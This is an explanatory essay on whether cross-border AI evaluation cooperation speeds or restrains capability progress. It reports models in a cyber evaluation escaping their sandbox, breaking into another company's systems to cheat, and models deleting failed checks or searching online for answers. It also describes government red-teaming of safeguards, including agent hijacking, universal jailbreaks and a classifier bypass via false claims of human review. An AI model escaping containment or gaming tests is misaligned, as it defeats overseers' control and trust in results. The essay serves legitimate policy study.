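# Does international cooperation on AI evaluation accelerate or restrain capability progress?

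## What is AI evaluation, and what would count as speeding or slowing progress?

AI evaluation is the testing of AI systems to find out what they can do and how they behave. Tests are run by the companies that build AI models, by outside researchers and, since 2023, by institutes that a number of governments have set up. Some of this work now crosses borders, as in 2024, when the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Many officials and researchers want more such cooperation because the risks of advanced AI also cross borders. Others suspect that working with a rival on AI, even on its safety, helps the rival. Both views depend on how testing affects a model and on what "progress" means.

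### From training to release

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly each of its many small processing units influences the next. A training program, not a person, sets these weights. It feeds the model an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats.

Pre-training is the most resource-intensive stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, developers run billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound through the model over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers may train the model further on hand-picked examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises each answer and adjusts the model's weights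 to favour rewarded answers. A computer can check answers in mathematics and programming, so no human has to judge them. Since early 2025, a growing share of capability gains has come from post-training and from giving models more computing power per question, which lets them work through intermediate steps before answering.

Finally, the developer combines the model with other software, such as a chat window and a filter for dangerous requests, and releases it. Releases vary in how much access they give. A company can keep the model on its own servers and give a small group of users access first, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot withdraw them.

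Developers test a model throughout its development. During post-training, they typically alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them, so their own tests guide the next round of training. A government institute usually tests the model later, when it is close to release or already out.

### Who does the testing

Developers have the fullest access to their models, but also a stake in the results of the evaluation. Independent evaluators, such as university groups and specialist non-profits, often have limited access, though they can find problems that a company's own team misses.

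AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks, whatever their official names. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute. The American one, CAISI, is part of NIST, the standards agency within the Department of Commerce. It has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and other developers to test models before public release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026). Developers often provide versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can see what the model does without those restrictions.

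The American institute now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI), and its independence is in doubt. The administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. A month later, staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the institute also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing leading models in August 2026 but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for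 testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The public record is therefore incomplete for anyone studying how government testing affects AI progress.

### The main kinds of evaluation

The simplest kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions by PhD-level virologists about the practical knowledge needed for laboratory work. Because the scoring is automatic, anyone with access can repeat the test and compare models. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that a set list of questions is a poor model of misuse, which involves false starts and follow-up questions. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once most of them score near the top.

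In red-teaming, people play the adversary. A biologist might ask a model for help with something it should refuse, get a refusal, and then break the request into innocent-looking steps until the model complies. Unlike a fixed benchmark, red-teamers can adapt to the model they are testing, but the outcome depends heavily on who is on the team and how long they try. The exercise also tends to end as soon as harmful text appears. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves unknown whether a person could have used the text or found as much with a web search.

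Human uplift studies make that missing comparison. One group attempts a task with the model and another without it, and the difference in their results is the uplift. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from a Washington think tank, cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If one person in ten had succeeded with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean about one in three.) But people who can write a protocol may not be able to carry it out. A trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found that AI had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage task. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result is a poor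 guide to the effect of late-2026 models.

Agent tests measure how far a model can get without human help when given a goal and tools, such as a command line. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The British institute reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can complete on their own was doubling every few months. These tests also carry risks that questionnaires don't. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and taken information that helped them cheat on the test.

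All four kinds share a limit that matters for measuring progress. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can establish only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. A model that completes a task has the capability, but one that fails may also have it, because the testers may not have found the right prompt or tools. Testers use prompting, tools, extra computing or further training to bring out a model's best performance, a process called elicitation. A score can therefore rise from one year to the next because the testing improved, even if the model hasn't changed. Counting that rise as AI progress would make evaluation appear to accelerate progress by definition.

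### What counts as cooperation

In diplomacy, "cooperation" ranges from signing a statement to sharing a laboratory. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, divide it into coordination and collaboration. Coordination means that several parties acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals, which they then pursue independently and in parallel. Collaboration means that they pursue shared goals jointly. They class the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024 as coordination and the joint testing by the American and British institutes as collaboration. In the Seoul statement, ministers from 27 nations and the European Union affirmed common intentions for AI.

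The difference matters in practice because coordination requires little sharing. Two institutes that agree to look for the same dangerous capability but test for it separately need only a shared document. Institutes that examine one model together, or pool their software for a trial run as the international network of AI safety institutes has done, share much more. Official language often doesn't specify which of the two a government means. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report with two co-leads from Beijing and one from Cambridge, calls for coordinated model evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". Either joint tests or parallel national tests to a common standard could produce such evidence.

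All of this is evaluation cooperation, which means bodies in two or more countries working together on testing AI. If the same countries pooled chips and researchers to train a new model, that would be development cooperation, which carries different risks.

### Three effects under one question

Asking whether evaluation cooperation speeds up or slows down AI runs together effects that can point in different directions.

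The capability frontier is the level reached by the most capable AI systems in the world at a given time, including unreleased ones. "Capability" here means what a system can do when someone uses it well, whether or not that is desirable. Cooperation speeds up progress if the frontier reaches a given level earlier than it would have without the cooperation, and slows progress if the frontier gets there later. Models improved rapidly in the same years that governments began testing together, but that timing alone is not evidence that joint testing caused the improvement.

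A country's position relative to its rivals can change without the frontier advancing, and vice versa. A gain that helps one country more than another is a differential advance. Bucknall and colleagues treat frontier progress and a rival's gains as two separate risks among the four they identify in cooperation on AI safety, since a state might accept one and refuse the other.

Their list does not include the timing of release, which is what testing affects most directly once a model is finished. In a domestic example, under an American executive order of June 2026, participating developers give the government certain models for up to 30 days before first releasing them to selected partners (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The capability already exists during those 30 days, but outsiders cannot use it yet. The arrangement may not even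 delay release if the 30 days overlap with the company's own final checks. Testing can also affect the frontier, because some developers have set capability thresholds, which are test results agreed in advance to trigger a precaution, a delay or a halt. A halt to further development would hold back the frontier as well as the release.

An example with invented numbers shows how the effects can differ. Country A has the best model in the world, which scores 100 on an agreed scale. The best model in country B scores 80. The developer of country A's model plans to release it on 1 March, and the two countries' institutes test it together in February.

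The test doesn't change the weights of A's model, so it scores 100 before and after. But B's testers take home a set of hard tasks and the program that grades them, both written by A's institute. B's developers train their own model against the grader, and its score rises to 85. The joint test also shows that A's model gives novices real help with a dangerous task, so A's developer spends six weeks building filters and monitoring before releasing the model to the public.

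| | Without the joint test | With the joint test |
|---|---|---|
| Capability frontier (A's model) | 100 | 100 |
| B's best model | 80 | 85 |
| A's lead over B | 20 | 15 |
| Release of A's model | 1 March | 12 April |

A customer waiting for the model sees restraint here, while a security official in country A sees a rival speeding up. A researcher who tracks only the best model in the world sees no change. The outcome also depends on the details. If B's institute had written the grader and A's developers had found it useful, A's model might have improved instead, which would have moved the frontier.

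### Why the answer matters, and to whom

People who want AI to advance faster, for the sake of medicine or science, have reason to object to delays. Waiting six weeks for a useful model matters far more to them than a five-point drop in one country's lead. But they need not oppose cooperation. Common methods allow one jurisdiction to build on another's test results, as Bucknall and colleagues note. A developer that faces one accepted test may also get to market sooner than one that faces several national tests.

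A later release date can do little for those who want slower progress. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, see some use in evaluations as shared reference points around which governments could build restrictions. But they also warn that training a powerful misaligned model (one whose aims differ from its developers') and using it inside the company could lead to a loss of control even before release. If that is the danger, the important measure of progress is how capable the most advanced models are, released or not. Cooperation that delayed every release by a month but slightly sped up the development of those models would leave people who want slower progress worse off.

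Governments that want to stay ahead look first at their lead over rivals. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a US government website, states, "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." NIST says the American institute's agreements with developers are meant partly to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". A leading country may turn down a joint test that would make everyone safer if it expects its rival to learn more from it. But it may also decide that some sharing is in its own interest. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides stood to gain from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

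## Why is testing a model usually not the same as improving it?

In the worked example of countries A and B, the joint test didn't change the score of A's model. Much of the case that evaluation cooperation poses little danger at the frontier rests on the assumption that testing a model leaves its capabilities unchanged. Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluations mostly assess a system and don't improve it, so cooperation on them is unlikely to advance the frontier directly.

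The hedges leave room for indirect effects, such as developers working harder towards a difficult new test. Bucknall and colleagues rank evaluation, along with shared infrastructure, as harder for rivals to cooperate on than written protocols or verification (checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it). But they think evaluation is hard mostly because of what a rival could learn or tamper with.

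Testing a model does not in itself make it more capable, but some other safety work can, because it changes the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. This can make the model both safer and better at its tasks, so two countries that worked on it together could hardly avoid working on capability.

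### What a training step does and a test doesn't

A toy model has a single weight, w, and multiplies its input by w. In this example, w is 2. A training example has the input 3 and the right answer 9, but the model outputs 6, which is 3 too low.

The training program squares the error, which gives 9, and works out how that number would change if w changed slightly. For an input x and a right answer y, the squared error is (wx − y)², and its slope with respect to w is 2(wx − y)x. Here that is 2 × (−3) × 3, or −18. The minus sign means that raising w would reduce the error. The program therefore moves w a small step against the slope:

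new w = 2 − 0.01 × (−18) = 2.18

With the new weight, the model outputs 6.54, and the squared error falls from 9 to about 6.05. Real training updates billions of weights at once in this way.

An evaluation starts the same way. The tester feeds in 3, gets 6, compares it with 9 and records a miss. The tester then moves on to the next task, leaving the weight w at 2. The final score is the number of passes divided by the number of tasks. Training differs only in that it also updates the weights, so a developer who gets hold of the tasks and the scoring program can train on them too.

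Suppose an institute gives a full-sized model ten tasks, each to arrange a call between people in different cities. The model passes seven and fails tasks 4, 7 and 9. The tester learns that the model can usually do this kind of work, though ten tasks give only a rough idea of how often (the 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate is about 40% to 89%). The transcripts, which record what the model did at each step, also show that all three failures involved a city where the clocks changed between the invitation and the call.

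The test has not improved the model. Its weights are unchanged, which anyone with the file could confirm. If the institute set the same ten tasks the next day, it should expect about seven passes again, give or take one or two because models choose their words partly at random. A student would probably do better the second time they sat the same exam, which may be why testing a model sounds a little like teaching it. A model can use corrections typed into the current session, but they are lost when the session ends unless someone saves them.

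### Which results carry a repair

A test result can still lead to a better model if somebody acts on it. The easiest way is for a developer to test several candidate versions and keep the one that scores highest. If the candidates' true abilities follow a bell curve, picking the better of two gains 0.56 standard deviations on average over picking at random, and picking the best of ten gains 1.54. A noisy test gives only part of that gain.

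Using a test to choose the best of several candidate models doesn't advance the capability frontier, because the winner existed before the test. The frontier advances if the developer builds the next round of training on the winner and gets further than it would have from another candidate. Developers routinely use their own tests this way. A foreign institute that tests one nearly finished model doesn't help them choose between candidates.

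The other way to act on a result is to find the fault and repair it. How much an evaluation helps with that depends on what the tester hands over. In the ten-task example, the institute could give the developer any of the following:

| What the institute hands over | What the developer learns | What the developer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The pass rate, 7 out of 10 | Roughly how good the model is | Find the failures and their cause |
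| The list of failed tasks | Where to look | Find what the failures have in common |
| Transcripts of the failures | Where each attempt went wrong | Work out why |
| A diagnosis: the model ignores clock changes | The cause | Design a repair and check that it works |

A pass rate provides almost no information about how to fix a model. It may show that there is a problem, but developers who run their own tests often know that already. A diagnosis of the cause can save them weeks of searching.

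But even with a good diagnosis, a developer doesn't know which of a model's billions of weights to change. To fix the scheduling problem, the developer would have to collect examples with clock changes and train the model again, or connect it to a calendar program. With ordinary software, an engineer who knows the cause of a fault may be able to fix it with a few lines of code. Much of the product around a model, such as account controls and connections to websites, is ordinary software. So the distinction between testing and improving is clearer for a model's capabilities than for the product around it.

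### The safeguard tests of 2025

The American and British institutes have deliberately helped with repairs of that second sort. When the American institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, NIST announced that the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's purpose as informing governments about AI's risks and helping developers make their systems more secure.

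Both companies published accounts of the work in September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American institute attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The testers found two new vulnerabilities, which they at first thought useless to an attacker because of other protections. They then combined the vulnerabilities with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. In certain circumstances, it would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

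The British institute worked on a different problem, the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. From May 2025 its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's restrictions that work for many different requests. OpenAI gave them access that no real attacker would have. They could use unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models without certain restrictions, and could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The two teams met about once a week, and the testers attacked again after OpenAI strengthened its defences. They produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to changes in the product's software or in how OpenAI enforced its rules, and others led the company to retrain parts of its classifiers, the separate models that detect forbidden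 content.

Anthropic's classifiers had similar weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), government testers could get past an early version by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the material. Anthropic fixed this, but another attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that the company restructured the whole safeguard instead of blocking that one method. The institutes tested several successive versions, so their testing did contribute to improvement, but of a filter rather than the model.

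Neither company reports that this work made its main model better at any task. OpenAI retrained its classifiers in response to the tests, but if someone removed those filters, the underlying model could do what it could do before. A stricter filter can even make a product less useful by refusing legitimate requests, and neither account gives figures on that.

Safety probably improved. OpenAI reports that the British institute judged the full set of safeguards to have become substantially stronger. Towards the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was finished. It is harder to judge how much safer the products became, because the companies published no success rates for the same attacks before and after the repairs, and everyone involved had an interest in describing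 the work as a success. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) also credits the work with "concrete security improvements", but refers readers to the companies' accounts for the details.

Better safeguards could affect the pace of AI by making models ready for release sooner. Bucknall and colleagues point out that progress in safety can make a system more suitable for deployment. If a company won't release a model until its biological safeguards are good enough, outside experts who help fix them can bring the release forward. OpenAI lists increased adoption of AI among the results of the work, but gives no evidence for it. The British testing ran from May through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, so it evidently didn't stop either release, but it's unknown whether it made them happen sooner.

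It is also hard to tell how much international cooperation contributed. OpenAI describes a separate project with each institute, while Anthropic mostly describes the institutes' findings together. Either institute might have found the same weaknesses on its own. But the companies had experts from two governments looking for faults, and each repair protected users in both countries.

### The Long March review of 1996

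All the parties to those exercises were allies or companies based in an allied country. A dispute over Chinese rockets shows what can happen when experts from a rival country assess a system.

On 15 February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket, on its first flight, crashed 22 seconds after lift-off. The crash destroyed Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by the American company Space Systems/Loral, and killed people in a nearby village (six by the official count, about a hundred by other estimates). Insurers refused to cover the next commercial satellite unless independent experts reviewed the Chinese investigation. China's state launch company then asked a Loral vice president to chair a review committee, and he recruited engineers from Loral, from its American competitor Hughes and from Europe.

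The committee didn't change the rocket's design. Its members read the Chinese reports, asked questions and toured factories. The Chinese engineers believed that a wire in the guidance system's inner frame had repeatedly come loose and reconnected. But their simulation reproduced only the first seven or eight seconds of the flight, and it didn't explain why a sensor on another part, the follow-up frame, had sent a flat signal the whole time. In early May the committee sent the launch company a report of about 200 pages, which named other places where the circuit might have broken and recommended tests. Around 20 May, Chinese engineers began testing the follow-up frame. They eventually traced the crash to deteriorated joints in an amplifier that served it.

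Loral had no export licence for the review. American agencies disagreed about the damage. The Defense Department thought the committee had very likely led China to the true cause, while the CIA saw no significant missile technology in the committee's report. In 1998 a team from several agencies concluded that China may have found the fault sooner because of the review. The team worried most about Chinese engineers having seen how Western engineers diagnose a failure, since they could apply the same approach to any rocket or missile.

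A select committee of the House of Representatives went further in its 1999 Cox Report, concluding that American satellite makers had "transferred missile design information and know-how" without the licences they needed. China rejected this in its official reply, available online as FAS's *Clumsy Distortion of the Facts* (1999). It maintained that Chinese scientists had found the fault independently, that the review committee had worked for only four days, and that poor welding in one component had nothing to do with the rocket's design.

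China's own dates support part of that defence. Its engineers listed the follow-up frame among four suspected causes in March, and on 9 April, before the committee first met, they decided to simulate its failure. But the decisive simulation took place in mid-May, about a week after the committee's draft arrived. According to the American investigation, the Chinese side had also told the committee in Beijing that it had ruled out every cause except the inner frame. China would probably have found the fault anyway, but the review probably saved it some time.

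In June 1996 Loral told the State Department that the damage to American interests appeared minimal, and in 1998 it maintained that its engineers had passed on no significant technology. But *Customs Service Probe Hits Loral With $20 Million Fine* (U.S. Customs Service, 2002) reports that, after the review, the company admitted to the State Department that it had unintentionally released sensitive information. Loral settled in January 2002 for $20 million, $6 million of which was for better export controls. In its agreement with the State Department, it neither admitted nor denied the charges but acknowledged that they were serious. The Justice Department had already dropped its own investigation, according to Energy Daily's *Loral And U.S. Government Settle 1996 Chinese Launch Matter* (2002).

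Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled in March 2003 for $32 million. SpaceNews reported that the 123 charges also covered a 1995 launch failure and other dealings with China. The two companies conceded more than Loral had. According to SpaceDaily's *Boeing and Hughes Electronics Sign Consent Agreement With State Dept* (2003), they accepted full responsibility for not obtaining licences, contradicting Hughes's earlier public statements, and acknowledged that such help could aid missile development.

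In an agreement with the U.S. Department of State that bears directly on AI testing, Loral accepted that helping a foreign launch company can require a licence even if all the information behind the help is public. In such a case, the law controls the expert's judgement about which facts matter. The government took a similar view of a written assessment. According to the Arms Control Association, Lockheed Martin paid $13 million over charges that included a 1994 technical assessment of a Chinese rocket motor. The association says the assessment was at issue because it might have revealed weaknesses for China to correct.

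It is still unclear whether the reviews made Chinese missiles more dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of the affair, notes that at least three classified studies reportedly found harm to American national security, and that China reported 28 successful launches in a row after the failures. Those launches don't settle the question, because China had announced 44 corrective measures by April 1997, and Loral denied that any of them came from the review.

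### Who gets the diagnosis

The review did not improve the world's best rockets, since Western companies already knew how to investigate a failure. If it had an effect, it helped China catch up, which makes it a possible case of differential advance. It also helped get a satellite launched: insurers had required an independent review before they would cover the satellite, which reached orbit that July.

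In the 2025 exercises, the US government and a close ally gave the diagnoses to American companies, so no rival gained from them. The nearest AI equivalent to the Loral case would be an American institute explaining to a Chinese developer why the developer's model fails. If the model lacked a capability, the developer would still have to collect data and train it again, so the explanation would probably help less than it did for a rocket with one bad component. General skill in finding faults would help more, because the developer could use it on every later model.

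A government could limit this risk by giving a rival only pass rates. But if its testers found a way around the filter that keeps the rival's model from helping with biological weapons, the rival couldn't work out how to fix the filter from a pass rate. The model's developer would need the transcript or the diagnosis, and those are the results it is most likely to learn something from.

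## What have countries exchanged when they test AI together?

The effect of a joint test depends on what the participants share, because an explanation of why a model fails helps a developer more than a pass rate does. The public record of exchanges between allies is fairly good. The American and British institutes have both tested unreleased models and compared their methods and findings. A wider network of institutes has shared test questions, software and raw outputs, but its first exercises used models that anyone could download. The United States and China have agreed to talk about how they test models, but there is no public sign that either has given the other a model, a test question or a result.

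### The American and British tests of 2024

In autumn 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each let the American and British government institutes, then called US AISI and UK AISI, test a model before its public release. Both models are now far behind the frontier, but the reports on them still describe in unusual detail how two countries tested the same unreleased system.

The first model was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the tests covered biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and the safeguards against misuse. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* lists the same domains except safeguards. The institutes say they had access to each model for a "limited period", but don't say how many days.

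Many of the tests ran the model as an agent. The testers' software sent it a description of the task and the available tools, and the model proposed a command. The software ran the command on an isolated virtual computer, sent back the output and repeated the cycle until the model finished or ran out of steps. According to the technical report on Sonnet by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), staff first tried this setup on a separate set of practice tasks. They read the results and changed any prompts or settings that were limiting the model's performance before running the full tests.

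These were the main scores, each next to the best score among the older models that the institutes ran for comparison:

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public cyber challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks at "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
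| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of these gaps are too small to mean much. On the public cyber challenges, o1 solved 18 out of 40 and the best comparison model solved 14. The American institute counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. There were only 13 "apprentice" tasks, meant for people with one to three years' experience in cybersecurity, so a gap of ten percentage points is about one task. The technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also gives two different scores for o1 on these tasks, 46% in the summary and 36% in the results section.

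In the British results, the upgraded Sonnet solved 36% of the apprentice tasks in its own test and 46% when the institute ran it again as a comparison for o1. The gap could be due to chance, a change in the test set-up, or a difference between the early and released versions of the model. Two governments that want comparable results have to agree on more than the questions, including the test set-up and the model version.

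The safeguard results for Sonnet were clearer. The American institute got past the built-in safeguards in most cases with publicly known jailbreaks, and the British institute found it could do so routinely.

The most valuable thing exchanged was access to the models, which both American developers gave to the British institute. The British and American institutes ran separate tests but worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings, so they presumably saw some of each other's results before publication. The American institute also ran its cyber tests of o1 with Inspect, the British institute's testing software, but Inspect is free to download, so the Americans didn't need a joint test to get it.

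The institutes withheld other material from the public. Of the 47 British cyber tasks, 32 were private, partly to keep them out of training data. The British institute published no biology results for either model. It isn't clear whether the two institutes exchanged private tasks or complete transcripts. Transcripts did circulate within the American government, where experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviewed o1's attempts at the cyber challenges.

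Nothing in the reports suggests that the tests advanced frontier AI capabilities. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools, so the institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. These changes to the testers' software did not alter o1 itself. An effect on release is harder to rule out, because both companies received initial findings before they released the models. But the institutes warned against treating the results as a judgement on whether a model was safe or appropriate to release. They published their findings four weeks after Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's.

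### The network's exercises

Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Just before the network's first meeting, the United States, Britain and Singapore ran a pilot test on Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had already published the model's weights, so nobody had to negotiate access or worry about leaks.

The questions were public too. One set was primary-school maths problems, another tested reading comprehension, and a third covered general knowledge in fourteen languages. The organisers knew that models already did very well on some of these, but they wanted to see whether three institutes would get the same score for the same model.

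Three teams that tested the same model on maths problems got different scores at first. Singapore measured 89.9%, while the other two ended up at 94.8% and 96.4% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how their programs picked the final answer out of the model's text, and to limits on how much the model could write while reasoning. A model that reasons correctly but runs out of space before it gives an answer gets no credit. After the fixes, Singapore's score for the same model rose to 96.2%.

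On reading comprehension, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The American team had the model write out its reasoning, gave it detailed instructions and spent extra time improving them. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 with the American prompts, 77.5 with Singapore's and 73.3 with Britain's. The score measures how well an answer matches the reference answer. By comparing notes, the other teams could see what the extra work on prompts had achieved. This transferred real elicitation know-how, although the example was basic and the benchmark was old.

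In February 2025 the network ran a second exercise, with one part on cybersecurity and one on languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language part, which involved institutes or government offices from nine members, but not the United States. The language part tested whether the safeguards of two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, still work in languages other than English. Both models again had published weights. The languages were English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

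The organisers started with 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. The institutes helped produce more than 6,000 new translations. Singapore then ran the tests in all ten languages, while Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese ones on their own systems. Another AI model judged the answers, and people at each institute checked its judgements in the languages they knew. In this exercise, then, the countries shared the raw answers and a common guide for marking them.

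Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with results generally within 10 to 15% of the English ones. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In some languages, including Mandarin and Kiswahili, a model sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. The AI judge was useful as a first check but missed subtle cases. These findings are tentative because they rest on a single run per language and few human reviewers.

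The organisers published the prompts, so a developer in any country can train on them. Because the prompts test whether a model handles harmful requests safely, training on them would mainly make a model better at refusing, or only make it look safer on this test.

The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to agents. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Participants tested whether agents leak sensitive information, help with fraud or carry out cyber attacks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) includes detailed results for leakage and fraud in eight languages, including Hindi, Korean and Mandarin. In the cyber tests, participants also studied the effects of different prompts and of bugs in the agents'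 virtual machines.

The United States stayed out of the third exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines each member's role in all three exercises, found no later exercise in the public record. The network has kept meeting, but since then it has published mostly advice.

### A new name and common guidance

In December 2025, the American institute hosted a meeting in San Diego where the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. NIST announced in February 2026 that it would use further discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for rigorous measurement.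 China is not among the members, which are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) published a best practice document for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic scoring. Much of it deals with elicitation. It recommends that testers first explore a model's behaviour on a few questions, then use 70 to 80% of the questions to adjust prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. If testers used the same questions for both, they could settle on prompts that happen to suit those questions, and the reported score would be too high.

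The document also recommends recording settings that can change a result, such as how much reasoning the model does, how many attempts it gets and whether its safeguards are on. It advises testers to keep full logs and read transcripts, especially of failed or strange runs. Models sometimes cheat by deleting checks they have failed or searching for the answers online, so the network advises cutting off internet access unless the task needs it.

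Public guidance of this kind is available to rivals, including Chinese laboratories, as well as to allies. But it doesn't cover how to build new tests, how to interpret results, red-teaming, human uplift studies or the special problems of testing agents. The ten members have therefore endorsed general good practice, and the document doesn't contain the test questions that would most help someone trying to raise a model's score.

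Evaluators have a reason to keep test questions private, because a model that has trained on them may score higher than it would on unseen ones. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, another contribution to the network's work, the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should publish enough for others to understand and trust their results. An evaluator can do this by publishing the method, settings and scores while withholding most of the questions.

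### Closer ties between pairs of allies

Some governments want to exchange more in pairs than they do in the network. On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership on AI security. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries' institutes will regularly exchange information on the capabilities of leading models, new risks and test methods. Sensitive reports can go through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

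Such reports could contain far more than the network publishes, including what a particular unreleased model can do. The announcement doesn't promise joint tests, however. The two governments are still "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Staff exchanges might be the most important of these, since a tester who spends a year at another institute learns how its people work, including much that nobody has written down.

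Japan and South Korea are at an earlier stage. On 8 and 9 October 2026 their institutes held their first joint technical workshop, with 30 researchers and engineers. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026), an article in a Japanese online newspaper, reported that the Japanese side presented its project to build safety and security benchmarks for generative AI in Japan. The Korean side presented its work on attacking models that handle images or sound as well as text. The two sides also discussed how to test models in different languages and cultures. The official account of the workshop mentions no signed agreement and no plan for a joint test.

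### The United States and China

Even discussing test methods is new for the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Their officials talked about AI in September 2026 during wider trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), as the summit ended, that it hadn't produced a formal AI agreement.

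In the statements that followed, China and the US committed to holding a dialogue on AI in November and setting up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides describing the dialogue in nearly the same words, as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits". Neither quoted passage mentions testing.

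In a speech in New York on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China expected to compare how they review advanced models before deployment and how they keep people responsible for oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Through a planned channel, either government could quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models. Bessent added that cooperation wouldn't mean the two countries' interests always aligned.

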